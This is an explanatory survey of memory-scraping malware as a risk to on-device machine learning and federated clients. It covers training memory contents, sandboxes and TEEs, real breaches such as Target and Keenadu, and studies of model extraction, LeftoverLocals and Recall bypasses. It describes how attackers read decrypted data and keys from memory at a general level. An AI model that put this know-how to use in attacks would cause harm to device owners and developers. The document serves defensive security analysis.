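# Memory-scraping malware as a threat to on-device machine learning and federated clients

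## What a federated client does and what its memory holds

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model using contributions from many devices instead of gathering their raw data in the open. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on data it already holds and sends the changes in the model to a central server. The server combines the changes from many clients and sends out the improved model for the next round. Google introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its uses since then: next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart reply on Android, speech recognition for Siri at Apple, and joint projects in which the clients are hospitals or banks.

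Federated learning is appealing because messages, photos and typing history stay on the device. To train on them, however, a phone has to copy them into its working memory (RAM), along with the model and many intermediate results, in a form the processor can use directly. Software that can read the memory of other running programs could collect any of this, a technique security researchers call memory scraping. There appear to be no public reports of its use against a federated client, and the concern rests on laboratory work and on reasoning about how training operates.

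### One round on a phone

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest public account of a working system, which Google was then running on about 10 million Android devices a day. In its successor, which Google now uses for its Gboard keyboard, phones upload encrypted examples and protected servers do the training, according to Daly and colleagues. The 2019 system is the relevant one for a client's memory because it trains on the phone itself.

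Between rounds, each app keeps its training examples in an "example store", such as a small database recording which suggestions the app showed and whether the user accepted them. Bonawitz and colleagues warned that malware, or someone taking the phone apart, might expose this data, and advised apps to encrypt it in storage and delete old records.

A round can start when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Android's job scheduler launches the federated learning runtime, the program that does the training, in its own process, and the runtime signals to the server that it is ready. The server picks a few hundred phones from the perhaps tens of thousands that report in. It sends each of them a plan (the computation to run, how to batch the data, how many passes to make) and a checkpoint with the current weights, the numbers that make up the model. From then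 on the weights are in the phone's memory.

Next the runtime fetches the records the plan specifies from the example store. Encryption in storage no longer protects these records, because ordinary training needs unencrypted inputs. The runtime can run inside the app that owns the data or in a central service hosted by another app. With a central service, the examples presumably pass through the memory of both the app that owns them and the service.

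Training then begins. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) describes the arithmetic, where A₀ is a batch of examples and Wₗ is the weights of layer l. In the forward pass, each layer computes Zₗ = Wₗ · Aₗ₋₁ and applies a simple function to the result to get its output Aₗ, known as its activations. The last layer produces a prediction, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, or label, which is also in memory.

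The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. For each layer it computes an error signal δₗ, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with Zₗ, and combines it with the layer's input:

dWₗ = δₗ · Aₗ₋₁

The result, dWₗ, is the gradient, which describes how each weight should change to fit this batch. The first layer's input, A₀, is the user's own data, so the data are a factor in that layer's gradient. Gradient inversion attacks use this dependence to try to reconstruct training examples from gradients.

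Finally, the client adjusts the weights, W_new = W_old − λ · dW, where the learning rate λ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Ait Messaoud and colleagues point out that someone who knows λ and has the weights from before and after a step can get the gradient by subtraction and division. Hiding the gradient therefore achieves very little if both sets of weights remain readable.

The client repeats this over many batches. In federated averaging, the algorithm Google mainly used, it then sends the server the difference between its final weights and the weights it received. *OLIVE* (2022), a study of protected aggregation on servers, notes that this model update is not strictly a gradient, although researchers often call it one. With plain gradient descent, the update is −λ times the sum of the gradients computed at each step. A program reading the client's memory mid-round could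 therefore see the gradient of a single small batch, while the server receives only an update that combines many batches.

After reporting, the runtime cleans up its temporary resources. Freeing memory does not by itself erase the contents, so traces may remain for a while after the round ends.

Malware nonetheless has little time to capture the gradients. Google's next-word model for Gboard had about 1.4 million weights, which take up less than 6 MB at four bytes each. Training took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes, spread over five days, and used data from 1.5 million users, or 500 a round if each took part once. On any one phone, the gradients may have existed for only a few minutes in those five days, probably at night while the phone was charging, whereas the example store was there the whole time.

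### What training adds to inference

Phones already run trained models to get answers, which is called inference, and iOS and Android both now include a language model for this. Inference, like training, puts private data in memory. Training adds several more kinds of data and keeps some of the data that inference uses there for longer.

| Object in memory | Inference | Federated training on the device |
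|---|---|---|
| User's data | The current input and the output | Batches of stored examples, with labels |
| Weights | Present and fixed | Present, and different after every step |
| Activations | Needed only briefly, for later layers | Most remain until the backward pass has used them |
| Error signals and gradients | Absent | Present for every batch |
| Optimizer state | Absent | None for plain gradient descent; two values per trained weight for common alternatives |
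| Model update | Absent | Present from the end of training until sent |

The activations make the largest practical difference. *MONET* (2026), which models the resources that training uses on hardware from small devices to data centres, explains that inference typically needs an activation only for the layers that follow, whereas training has to keep most of them to compute gradients. There are exceptions, such as the common layer function ReLU, for which the backward pass needs only the sign of each output. *DAF* (2025), a system for compressing stored activations, describes them as the dominant use of memory when mobile devices train. The thesis *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) adds that frozen weights, which training does not change, still have to be in memory during the backward pass.

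*AdFL* (2026), a federated system for online advertising that trains inside a web browser, used 47 MB of memory on a Samsung S21 at the start and 192 MB after 15 rounds of local training on 374 advertisement records. The records took up less than 1.5 MB on disk but about 50 MB once loaded. The model is small, and a local training round took under half a second.

At the other end, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro. They froze the base model and trained only a small add-on called an adapter, so gradients and optimizer state covered a fraction of a percent of the weights. Even so, memory peaked at 4.7 GB for examples of 256 tokens (word pieces), and iOS killed the process at 512 tokens. They then used checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the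 rest during the backward pass. This reduced memory use to 4.1 GB for 1,024-token examples, with activations taking up roughly half a gigabyte. Checkpointing leaves fewer activations in memory at any instant, though each layer's activations are recomputed when the backward pass reaches it.

Geyko and colleagues tested personalization rather than federated learning, and the adapter never left the phone. They present this as a privacy gain because gradients sent off a device can help someone reconstruct the training data. Keeping the adapter on the phone does protect against a curious server, but not against software that can read the phone's memory. The exposure also lasts far longer than in Google's short rounds, because training on a history of a few hundred records takes hours.

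Gradients are mostly less useful to malware on the device than the raw training examples, which sit in the same process and can be read without reconstruction. Gradients and updates become more useful when the malware arrives too late for the examples, or when a design shields the examples but leaves the training computation in ordinary memory. The malware may also target the model's weights. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) treats the data, the model and the training program as distinct assets that may have different owners, and the model is often a company's intellectual property. A memory scraper on a phone could therefore harm the user, the developer or both.

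### Who can read a program's memory

On Android, a malicious app with no extra privileges normally cannot read a federated client's memory. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* page, Android gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, stops one app from reading another's data.

A process with root rights, the administrator's powers on a Linux-based system, can ordinarily inspect other processes unless additional rules, such as Android's SELinux policies, prevent it. The kernel needs no permission because it manages every app's memory. Arm processors, which most phones use, define these privileges as exception levels. Azeria Labs, which publishes Arm security training, lists them as EL0 for ordinary programs, EL1 for the kernel, EL2 for a hypervisor (software that runs whole operating systems as guests) and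 EL3 for the secure monitor, which controls the entire system. Firmware, the low-level code beneath the operating system, can be as powerful as any software above it. Someone who physically has the phone has further options, such as gaining root rights or opening the case.

An operating system is compromised when an attacker controls the kernel or other privileged software, and the isolation between apps then no longer holds. Phone makers now plan for this case. Ang and Jiang (2026) announced a Google design meant to keep personal data isolated even then, in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*.

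The hardware defense against memory scraping is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the main operating system cannot read. On Arm chips, TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. According to *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021), even malicious privileged software in the normal world cannot access the secure world. Android's version is Trusty, which runs on the same processor as Android but is kept separate by hardware and software, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* page.

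The protection works in only one direction. Azeria Labs notes that code in the TEE can read and modify the normal world's data, so a flaw in the secure world may expose everything. Duy and colleagues point out that TrustZone requires trust in the secure kernel and all the software above it, while Intel's SGX requires trust in only the protected program and the processor.

TEEs commonly support remote attestation, which gives a distant party cryptographic proof of which code is running inside. Google's 2019 system already used Android's own form of attestation to check that participating phones and apps were genuine. This was meant to protect the shared model from bad contributions.

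Secure aggregation and differential privacy, the best-known protections in federated learning, work on the numbers that clients send. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. In the version Bonawitz and colleagues describe, phones first establish shared secrets, then upload masked updates, and finally reveal just enough for the server to unmask the total. The work this requires grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limited each group to hundreds. Bonawitz and colleagues justified the protocol partly as a defence against someone reading the server's memory, who would find only masked updates there. The phone, however, must hold the unmasked update before masking it.

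Differential privacy uses noise to set a mathematical limit on what a result reveals about any one person. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Systems add the noise at different points in the process, which determines whom it protects against.

### The attacker most studies assume

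Studies of leakage from clients generally assume that the attacker has already done the difficult part, which is gaining control of a machine. Mo and colleagues assume an adversary with full control of the client or the server, including root privileges. This adversary is honest-but-curious, meaning that it lets training run as intended but tries to infer what it can from the model or the gradients. Ait Messaoud and colleagues assume much the same and add physical access to the machine.

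This assumption is a reasonable way to isolate what leaks, but it fits real malware imperfectly. An attacker whose malware has root rights has no reason to avoid tampering. On the other hand, the assumption takes as given the step that the app sandbox exists to prevent. The resulting experiments can show what is exposed once the operating system is compromised, but not how often this happens.

The victim may be someone other than the phone's owner. Mo and colleagues consider a client-side adversary who is the device's user, sees successive versions of the shared model and tries to learn about the other participants. This user is well placed to attempt membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training data, and property inference, which deduces a trait such as gender that the model was never meant to reveal. Gradient inversion, in the form Ait Messaoud and colleagues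 consider, targets the data of the device on which the attacker is running, which makes it by far the closest of the three attacks to malware stealing from a phone's owner.

The explicit link between such malware and federated learning comes from the same 2022 paper, which introduced GradSec, a prototype that trains selected layers inside TrustZone. In the background section, Ait Messaoud and colleagues write that "memory scraper malwares" may compromise a client's operating system, libraries or the device itself and scan its RAM, leaking the gradients and disclosing the client's data in full. Their only source for this is Rodríguez's *Evolution and characterization of point-of-sale RAM scraping malware* (2017), a study of malware that takes card data from shops' payment terminals.

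## Field reports of malware that reads memory or controls the operating system

The payment-terminal malware that Ait Messaoud and colleagues cite is the best-documented use of memory scraping in crime. More recently, investigators have found malware that reads the memory of web browsers and software build servers, and malware built into the firmware of phones and tablets. None of these cases is publicly reported to have involved a federated client, but they show what access criminals can get and what they do with it.

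### Card data in payment terminals

A payment terminal, or point-of-sale system, is usually an ordinary computer attached to a card reader. According to *Malware Targeting Point of Sale Systems*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, this computer collects and processes the data on a card's magnetic stripe. The stripe holds the account number, expiry date and cardholder's name, which criminals can copy onto a counterfeit card.

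*PoS RAM Scraper Malware*, Huq's study for the security company Trend Micro, follows card data through a purchase. Industry rules required shops to encrypt card data when they stored it or sent it over the internet, but not when it crossed their own networks. During processing, however, all of it sat in the terminal's RAM as plain text. Visa explained in a 2013 alert to merchants that the payment program has to decrypt the data to complete the authorization. Similarly, a federated client has to decrypt its training examples to train on them.

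Early card-stealing malware mostly recorded keystrokes, so it missed part of the data on the card's magnetic stripe. The earliest evidence of memory scraping that Huq found is a Visa alert of October 2, 2008, about criminals who put debugging tools on terminals to copy card data out of RAM. Purpose-built scrapers followed, and Verizon, which investigates breaches for other companies, found them in 4% of its cases in 2009 and 14% in its 2014 report.

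Rodríguez's survey, *Evolution and characterization of point-of-sale RAM scraping malware*, covers 22 scraper families from 2009 to 2015. It classifies them by how they infect a terminal and stay there, how they find the right program and data, and how they send the data out. Rodríguez judged the malware to be immature and so predictable that tools for monitoring processes and network traffic could easily detect it.

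Even immature malware was enough for one of the largest card thefts on record, at the American retail chain Target in late 2013. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017), attackers entered Target's network around November 12 with credentials stolen from a supplier. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) pieced together the later steps from press coverage and outside analyses, because Target had not finished its own investigation. The attackers first put scrapers on a few terminals and had infected most of Target's terminals by November 30. In the first half of December they collected 11 GB of stolen data.

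The states' investigation found that the breach affected more than 41 million payment card accounts and the contact details of more than 60 million customers. The malware took the card numbers from the terminals' memory, but the contact details probably came from a customer service database that the attackers also reached, so the larger figure is a poor measure of what memory scraping took. Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia.

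The Senate staff cited reports that Target's attackers used a tailored version of BlackPOS, which sold on criminal forums for $1,800 to $2,300. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", but a Department of Homeland Security official described the malware in the attack as "incredibly sophisticated". Target's security software reportedly raised urgent alerts about the programs moving the data out, and the security team did not act on them. Target executives testified that they learned of the breach on December 12, when the Department of Justice contacted the company.

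Scraping payment terminals was profitable for several reasons, most of which do not apply to a phone that trains a model. A terminal handles cards all day, whereas Google's keyboard model trained on each phone only briefly. Card data follows a published standard, and an account number has at most 19 digits ending in a check digit, so it is easy to recognize in memory. A gradient has no standard layout and means little without its model. Thieves could also sell card data immediately, and the newest batches fetched the highest prices.

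Visa's remedy does not carry over easily to phones either. *Retail Merchants Targeted by Memory-Parsing Malware* (2014) advised merchants to encrypt card data inside a secure card reader or to apply strict security controls to the terminal. Encrypting at the reader works because the terminal only has to pass the card number on, but a phone has to compute with its training examples, so the equivalent would be to move the training into protected hardware.

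### Secrets in build servers and browsers

Attackers also scrape memory for passwords and keys that open other systems. In March 2025, attackers tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub. Software projects used it in their automated builds, in which a server assembles and tests each new version of a program. Build servers often hold secrets, such as the keys for publishing the finished software.

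According to Fluid Attacks' vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-30066*, attackers changed the existing version labels of a third-party GitHub Action to point to malicious code. Projects that had been using an older release therefore ran the attackers' script, which took secrets from the memory of the build process and printed them in the build log. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. The agency also added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

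Fluid Attacks reports that the attack reached more than 23,000 repositories, or code projects, over March 14 and 15. Probably fewer lost secrets. The security company StepSecurity found secrets in the logs of "multiple" public repositories on March 15, where anyone could read them, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised*.

A build server and a hospital's training server are both general-purpose machines that run other people's software automatically. On either one, a tampered component starts out inside the job and, unlike on a phone, has no app sandbox to escape. Federated learning between institutions is therefore probably more exposed to this kind of attack than federated learning on phones, although there appear to be no reports of such an attack against a training client.

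The browser case involves VoidStealer, an infostealer, meaning malware that collects saved passwords, login sessions and similar data. Chrome on Windows encrypts such data under a master key, which its App-Bound Encryption feature is supposed to protect. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* reports that the malware gets around this feature and can hijack a user's logged-in sessions. Researchers at the security company Gen Digital found that it bypasses the feature by taking the master key from the browser's memory. Windows Report's *VoidStealer Malware Exploits Chrome Memory to Extract Encryption Keys*, which relays their findings, adds that criminals have offered VoidStealer as a paid service since late 2025 and that version 2.0 introduced the memory technique.

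Chrome encrypted its stored data, and the attackers responded by reading the key from memory. Attackers could do the same to apps that follow Bonawitz and colleagues' advice to encrypt stored training examples. AdFL, the advertising system that trains inside a browser, would also keep its data in a kind of program whose memory criminals already read. These cases are only partly similar to the reported attack, because VoidStealer reportedly targets a single key and Chrome runs web pages in separate processes.

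Both of these attacks stole short pieces of data that were immediately useful. The malware also ran on Windows PCs and build servers, where programs are often less strictly separated than apps on a phone. On Android, malware usually needs control of the operating system, or of something close to it, to get past the sandbox.

### Phones and tablets that arrive infected

Keenadu, an Android backdoor, is the closest known match for the attacker that federated learning studies assume. The security company Kaspersky described it in February 2026 after finding it in the firmware of tablets from several brands. According to Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* (2026), someone inserted it during the firmware build, before the tablets reached their owners. It injected itself into Zygote, the process from which Android starts every app.

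As a result, every app on an infected device carries a copy of Keenadu in its address space, the memory that belongs to that app, according to Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware-level malware*. The Android sandbox offers little protection because the malicious code runs inside each app's process under that app's identity. If an app on such a tablet ran a federated learning runtime, Keenadu would presumably be in the runtime's process too, alongside the training examples and gradients.

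That last step is an inference from how Android starts apps. Keenadu is documented as downloading further modules that target data in particular apps, and there appear to be no reports of a module aimed at machine learning. Kaspersky had identified only about 13,000 infected devices, mostly in Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands, according to TechRadar's *A dangerous new Android backdoor has been found*. The malware stays inactive on devices whose language or time zone is associated with China.

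On October 8, 2026, the Romanian security company Bitdefender reported a larger campaign involving Midnight Mimosa, malware that comes preinstalled on cheap Android phones with chips from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that Bitdefender saw it on thousands of devices in more than 150 countries over about two years. Mexico, France and Italy had the largest shares. Many of the phones were unbranded or counterfeit, including imitations of Samsung Galaxy phones and iPhones, and ordinary online marketplaces sold them. One that Bitdefender examined cost about $180.

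The central component is an app in the firmware that the owner cannot uninstall. It has system-level privileges, so it can install and remove other apps, grant them permissions, and download and run more code without the owner's approval. Bitdefender found that it had installed at least 32 apps disguised as weather, note-taking and similar utilities. These apps load real advertisements in invisible windows, and advertisers pay for those ads. Some of the apps also generate clicks automatically.

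Ad fraud is therefore the established purpose. The evidence is less clear on proxy traffic, in which criminals route their own internet connections through other people's phones. *Bitdefender finds preinstalled Android malware you can't uninstall, seen in 150 countries* (Paganini, 2026) described the malware as building a proxy botnet, a network of infected phones that carry this traffic. Antoniuk said the malware's capabilities would allow botnet use. The malware also collects information about the device and its installed apps, which is far less than the contents of their memory.

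System-level privileges are also weaker than control of the kernel. An app that can grant permissions could expose a lot of personal data, but on a properly configured phone Android still stops it from reading another app's RAM. Midnight Mimosa's operators could try to get past this limit because they can install any code, but nothing in Antoniuk's account suggests that they did.

Midnight Mimosa is part of a wider problem. Finland's national cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, has warned consumers about malware that comes preinstalled on Android televisions, TV boxes and other home devices. In the worst cases, the malware is in a write-protected part of the firmware, so the owner cannot remove it.

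An attacker who compromises firmware does not have to time the attack to match a training round, because the malware is there before the first round starts and stays for as long as the owner keeps the device. It then matters much less that gradients exist only briefly. However, a federated learning operator may never admit these devices, since a counterfeit device might fail the attestation check that Google's 2019 system used.

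Commercial spyware such as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, gains similar control in a different way, by exploiting flaws in a phone's software. Its operators usually use it to follow a chosen person's messages, calls and location. With that much access, they would seldom need a model update to find out what someone had typed. Spyware matters more here as a reminder that investigators may miss attacks, because its operators infect few phones and work hard to hide.

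### Trojans that never touch another app's memory

Much phone malware takes private data without compromising the operating system. RatHat, an Android banking trojan that the security company Zimperium analyzed, is a recent example. According to *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026), it reaches phones through text messages and advertisements that lead to fake download pages. Once installed, it pressures the user to turn on Android's accessibility service, which is meant to help people with disabilities and can read the screen and operate other apps.

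With this permission, RatHat places fake login screens over banking apps and collects the passwords and one-time codes that people enter. It also intercepts text messages. Arntz's list of its capabilities does not include reading other apps' memory, which would add little because victims type the valuable data themselves.

RatHat also uses the accessibility permission to turn on a debugging feature meant for app developers, which gives it shell access, the ability to run system commands on the phone. Cleafy's *From BlackCat to Panda Workshop* describes this access as outside Android's permission model. The resulting service keeps running after the user removes the malicious app, until the phone restarts. With shell access, RatHat records where a finger touches the screen and works out PINs and unlock patterns by matching the positions to known keypad layouts.

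Shell access gives RatHat more power than an ordinary app has, but less than root. On a normal phone, the shell cannot read the memory of most installed apps, including an app that hosts a federated client. RatHat is an example of a trojan that starts with a permission the user grants and gradually extends its control. Cleafy expects that other malware families may copy this approach.

Cleafy found nearly 100 installations of the RatHat operators' control panel since April 2026, in parallel campaigns against Europe, Latin America and South-East Asia, and concluded that the developers probably rent the malware to other criminals. RatHat uses Google's Gemini models to work out where to tap on unfamiliar phones, and its control panel uses a language model to estimate victims' bank balances from their text messages. Between late 2025 and September 2026 the developers replaced the panel completely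 but made few changes to the malware on the phone, so its access to the phone was evidently already good enough for their purposes.

Against a federated keyboard model, memory scraping compares poorly with a trojan that has accessibility permission. The trojan can record much of what would become training examples as people type it, all day, and its operator does not need to know that a model exists. Federated learning still adds risk when the attacker wants the model itself or data that never appears on the screen, such as a history of past behavior in an example store.

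### The missing federated case

A brief search of public reporting found no case of malware in the field taking gradients or model updates from a federated client, or reading a model's weights from a phone's memory. The search could easily have missed a case in a specialist or non-English publication, and even a thorough search could not rule out thefts that nobody noticed.

Infected phones and federated clients have probably not overlapped much. In 2019 Google's federated learning system ran on about 10 million Android devices a day, or 0.4% of the roughly 2.5 billion in use. If Keenadu's 13,000 known devices had taken part at the same rate, about 50 of them would have trained a model on any given day. This estimate is rough because the dates do not match and infected tablets are not typical Android devices, but it suggests that malware could be widespread for years without encountering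 many training rounds, unless its operators looked for them.

Investigators also tend to find malware by its side effects. At Target, the stolen cards appeared on criminal marketplaces. The build server attack left secrets in public logs, and Midnight Mimosa's ad fraud needs a stream of network traffic to earn money. Someone who stole gradients from a phone would cause no fraudulent charges and might copy only a few megabytes.

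Even known malware can have unknown functions. Keenadu and Midnight Mimosa both download additional code after infection, and analysts can describe only the modules they collect. Counts of infected devices are also incomplete, because security companies monitor only some of the world's phones. Bitdefender observed Midnight Mimosa on "thousands" of devices over two years, and the true total may be much higher.

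The lack of a known case is also weak evidence that the theft would be difficult. The criminals in these reports took card numbers, login sessions, publishing keys and advertising money, which they could sell or use at once. Gradients have no comparable immediate value. Attackers might have more reason to read a client's memory if the models on phones became valuable enough to steal.

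## Experiments that read the memory of devices running machine learning

Some of the models on phones are valuable. A company that licenses face recognition software from the Chinese supplier Face++ for offline use pays $50,000 to $200,000 a year, according to *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020). That study is one of several in which researchers took private data or models from phones and computers running machine learning. Most of these studies examined programs using a trained model, and only one, a forensic study of PCs, also examined models during training.

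### Models taken from phone apps

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant, and identified 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left the model unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy it out of the package. On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant.

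A phone cannot run an encrypted model, so the app must first decrypt it in memory. The researchers installed apps with encrypted models on their own phones and used widely available analysis software to look for the decrypted copy. They selected 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. They could not test many of the others, some of which required a local bank account or would not install. They extracted models from 18 of the 29 (62%, though the paper reports 66%). Because many developers buy the same models from the same suppliers, the 18 extractions affected 347 apps.

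The success rate is only a rough guide. The researchers chose the Chinese apps partly because their models were popular, so the sample does not represent all apps. They also deliberately kept their method simple, and a more skilled attacker would probably have done better.

In 12 of the 15 apps that the paper describes in detail, the researchers captured the model just before the app released the memory, so the decrypted copy had stayed intact until the app finished with it. One lending app encrypted each model and then the archive containing them, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory.

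The attacker in this study owns the phone and can inspect any app on it. Malware on someone else's phone would first have to get past the Android sandbox. The results therefore apply most directly to Mo and colleagues' client-side adversary, the device's own user. Encrypting the checkpoint in storage would not hide the shared model from that user.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose apps leaked models, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not understood the consequences. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for hardware support. The fifth, whose encrypted models the researchers had extracted, began working on stronger protection with outside security companies. Hardware protection was difficult partly because 54% of the apps ran their models on the phone's graphics processor (GPU), which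 code inside a trusted execution environment could not easily use.

These apps are at least six years old. Protection may have improved since, and methods for recovering models have improved too. Developers can compile a model into machine code, which makes it harder to extract than an ordinary model file. In *NeuroScope* (2025), Wu, Zou and colleagues reverse-engineered a commercial compiled model by analyzing the program as it ran, and learned enough to construct inputs that mislead it.

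### Prompts in local chatbots

Chatbot prompts are the user's own data, unlike model weights, which belong to the developer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on a PC. The study aims to help investigators find evidence on a seized computer, so it assumes they have legal authority to copy the computer's entire memory and disk.

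Murtuza ran ten prompts through each program on Windows and Linux, captured memory during the chats, and examined the disk after shutting the machine down. While llama.cpp is running, its memory holds the prompt, the model's weights and the generated text. These disappear when the program ends or the computer shuts down, although the operating system may already have copied some of them to a swap file on disk.

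The study's recovery rates are for data saved to disk. LM Studio saved all ten prompts and all ten answers. Ollama saved every prompt typed at its command line, but not the answers. llama.cpp saved nothing in its interactive mode, and Murtuza concluded that a memory capture or the swap file might be the only way to recover those prompts. The study is good evidence that this data is in memory, but it does not show how reliably someone could extract it.

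An intruder who found LM Studio on a computer would not need to scrape its memory. Similarly, an intruder on a phone that trains a model would probably start with the example store and turn to memory only if the app encrypted that store properly or deleted old examples quickly.

### Data left behind in graphics memory

In the experiments above, someone had privileged access to the machine or owned it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports a flaw of the same name in several makers' GPUs that an ordinary app with normal access to the GPU could exploit without administrator rights. GPUs perform the large matrix multiplications that machine learning depends on, and programs put values they use repeatedly in small, fast areas of the GPU called local memory. Some GPUs did not clear these areas between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left.

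The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a desktop computer with an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT graphics card. Their spying program could collect about 5.5 MB each time it ran on the GPU, which added up to 181 MB over one query to a language model with 7 billion weights. From this data, they reconstructed the model's answers as it produced them. The reconstructed text contained some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easily good enough to follow.

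The data leaked in the demonstration was not enough to rebuild the model, so the attacker had to recognize the model as a public one and download a copy. The researchers also replaced one of llama.cpp's calculations with their own version, which used local memory the way optimized GPU code normally does. They believed a more complicated method would work against the original program, but they did not demonstrate one.

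On phones, the researchers showed only that test values could pass from one app to another, on an iPhone 12 Pro and two Android phones with Qualcomm chips. The leak worked when the two apps ran side by side or when someone switched quickly between them, but the researchers could not get a malicious app to use the GPU in the background while another app was in front. This makes a phone that trains only while idle a difficult target, since nobody is likely to be switching between apps.

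Sorensen and Khlaaf tested GPUs from seven makers and reported the flaw to all of them before publishing.

| GPU maker | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leaks on an iPhone, an iPad and a MacBook Air | Included fixes in its A17 and M3 chips. The iPad appeared to have a patch by January 2024, but the MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leaks on two phones | Released a firmware patch for some devices |
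| AMD | Leaks on three GPUs | Confirmed the flaw and later added an optional protective mode |
| Imagination | No leak on the phone tested, but Google found leaks on other devices | Released a fix in December 2023 |
| Arm | Non-zero values, but no confirmed leak | Concluded that the values did not come from another program |
| Nvidia | No leak | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | No leak | Did not reply |

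AMD's fix is the weakest of these for people who never change their settings. According to AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began rolling out a mode in May 2024 that stops programs from using the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. The mode is off until an administrator turns it on, because it can slow down computers where several programs would otherwise use the GPU at once. In July 2025, 18 months after the flaw became public, AMD was still planning Windows drivers with the mode for some older cards. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes the same optional mode as the remedy for a related flaw.

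Training uses the GPU for the same kind of matrix multiplication, so it would presumably leave fragments of activations, error signals or gradients in local memory on an affected device. Sorensen and Khlaaf tested only a chatbot, and fragments from training might be much harder to interpret. The risk seems greatest for institutions that train on shared computers, where a spying program could run continuously. The researchers observed the leak on multi-user Linux servers and between Docker containers, which companies commonly use to keep programs apart. They also warned that victims are very unlikely to notice, because GPUs do not log this kind of read.

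### Windows Recall

Microsoft's Recall feature is a commercial example of how data can be well protected in storage but exposed in use. TechSpot quotes the Swiss-based security researcher Alexander Hagenah as saying that Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores the result in a database. The user can then search for anything that appeared on the screen. This database resembles an example store, since both hold a detailed record of what someone has done on a device, though Recall does not take part in federated learning.

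The version that Microsoft nearly launched in 2024 kept this database unencrypted, and any app on the computer could copy it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Hagenah released a program, TotalRecall, that copied it. Microsoft withdrew the feature and redesigned its security. The new version encrypts the data and decrypts it inside an enclave, a type of TEE, after the user signs in with Windows Hello, which can check a face or fingerprint. Microsoft began releasing it in April 2025 as an opt-in feature on Copilot+ PCs, its category of computers for running AI locally, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026).

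In March 2026 Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, a program that obtains the data after the enclave has decrypted it. To show the user their history, the enclave passes decrypted screenshots and text to an ordinary Windows process. The technology blogger Voss explains that this process has no special privileges and keeps the decrypted content in its memory while the history is open. Hagenah's program inserts itself into the process and collects the content.

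The program needs no administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. It does not break the encryption, and it has to wait for the user to sign in before it can get most of the data, but Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* reports that it can get the most recent cached screenshot without a sign-in. Hagenah praised the enclave itself but criticized the weak protection around it.

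According to iTnews, the program requests data through Recall's own interfaces from inside the trusted process, so unlike memory scrapers on payment terminals, it does not have to search raw memory for recognizable patterns. The underlying weakness is similar, though, because in both cases the attacker waits for legitimate software to decrypt the data.

Hagenah reported his findings to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. The company opened a case nine days later and concluded that the behavior was within Recall's documented security design and not a vulnerability. It also pointed out that Recall limits how long access lasts and restricts repeated queries, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. PC Gamer added that a complete fix would probably require changes to the foundations of Windows.

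Microsoft reasonably argues that the program does nothing Windows forbids. Malware running under a user's account can already do a lot of damage, including reading many of that user's files. But Neowin notes that Microsoft redesigned Recall partly to stop malware from gaining access when the user signs in, and Hagenah's program does this. The redesign did make the data harder to steal, since an attacker can no longer simply copy the database.

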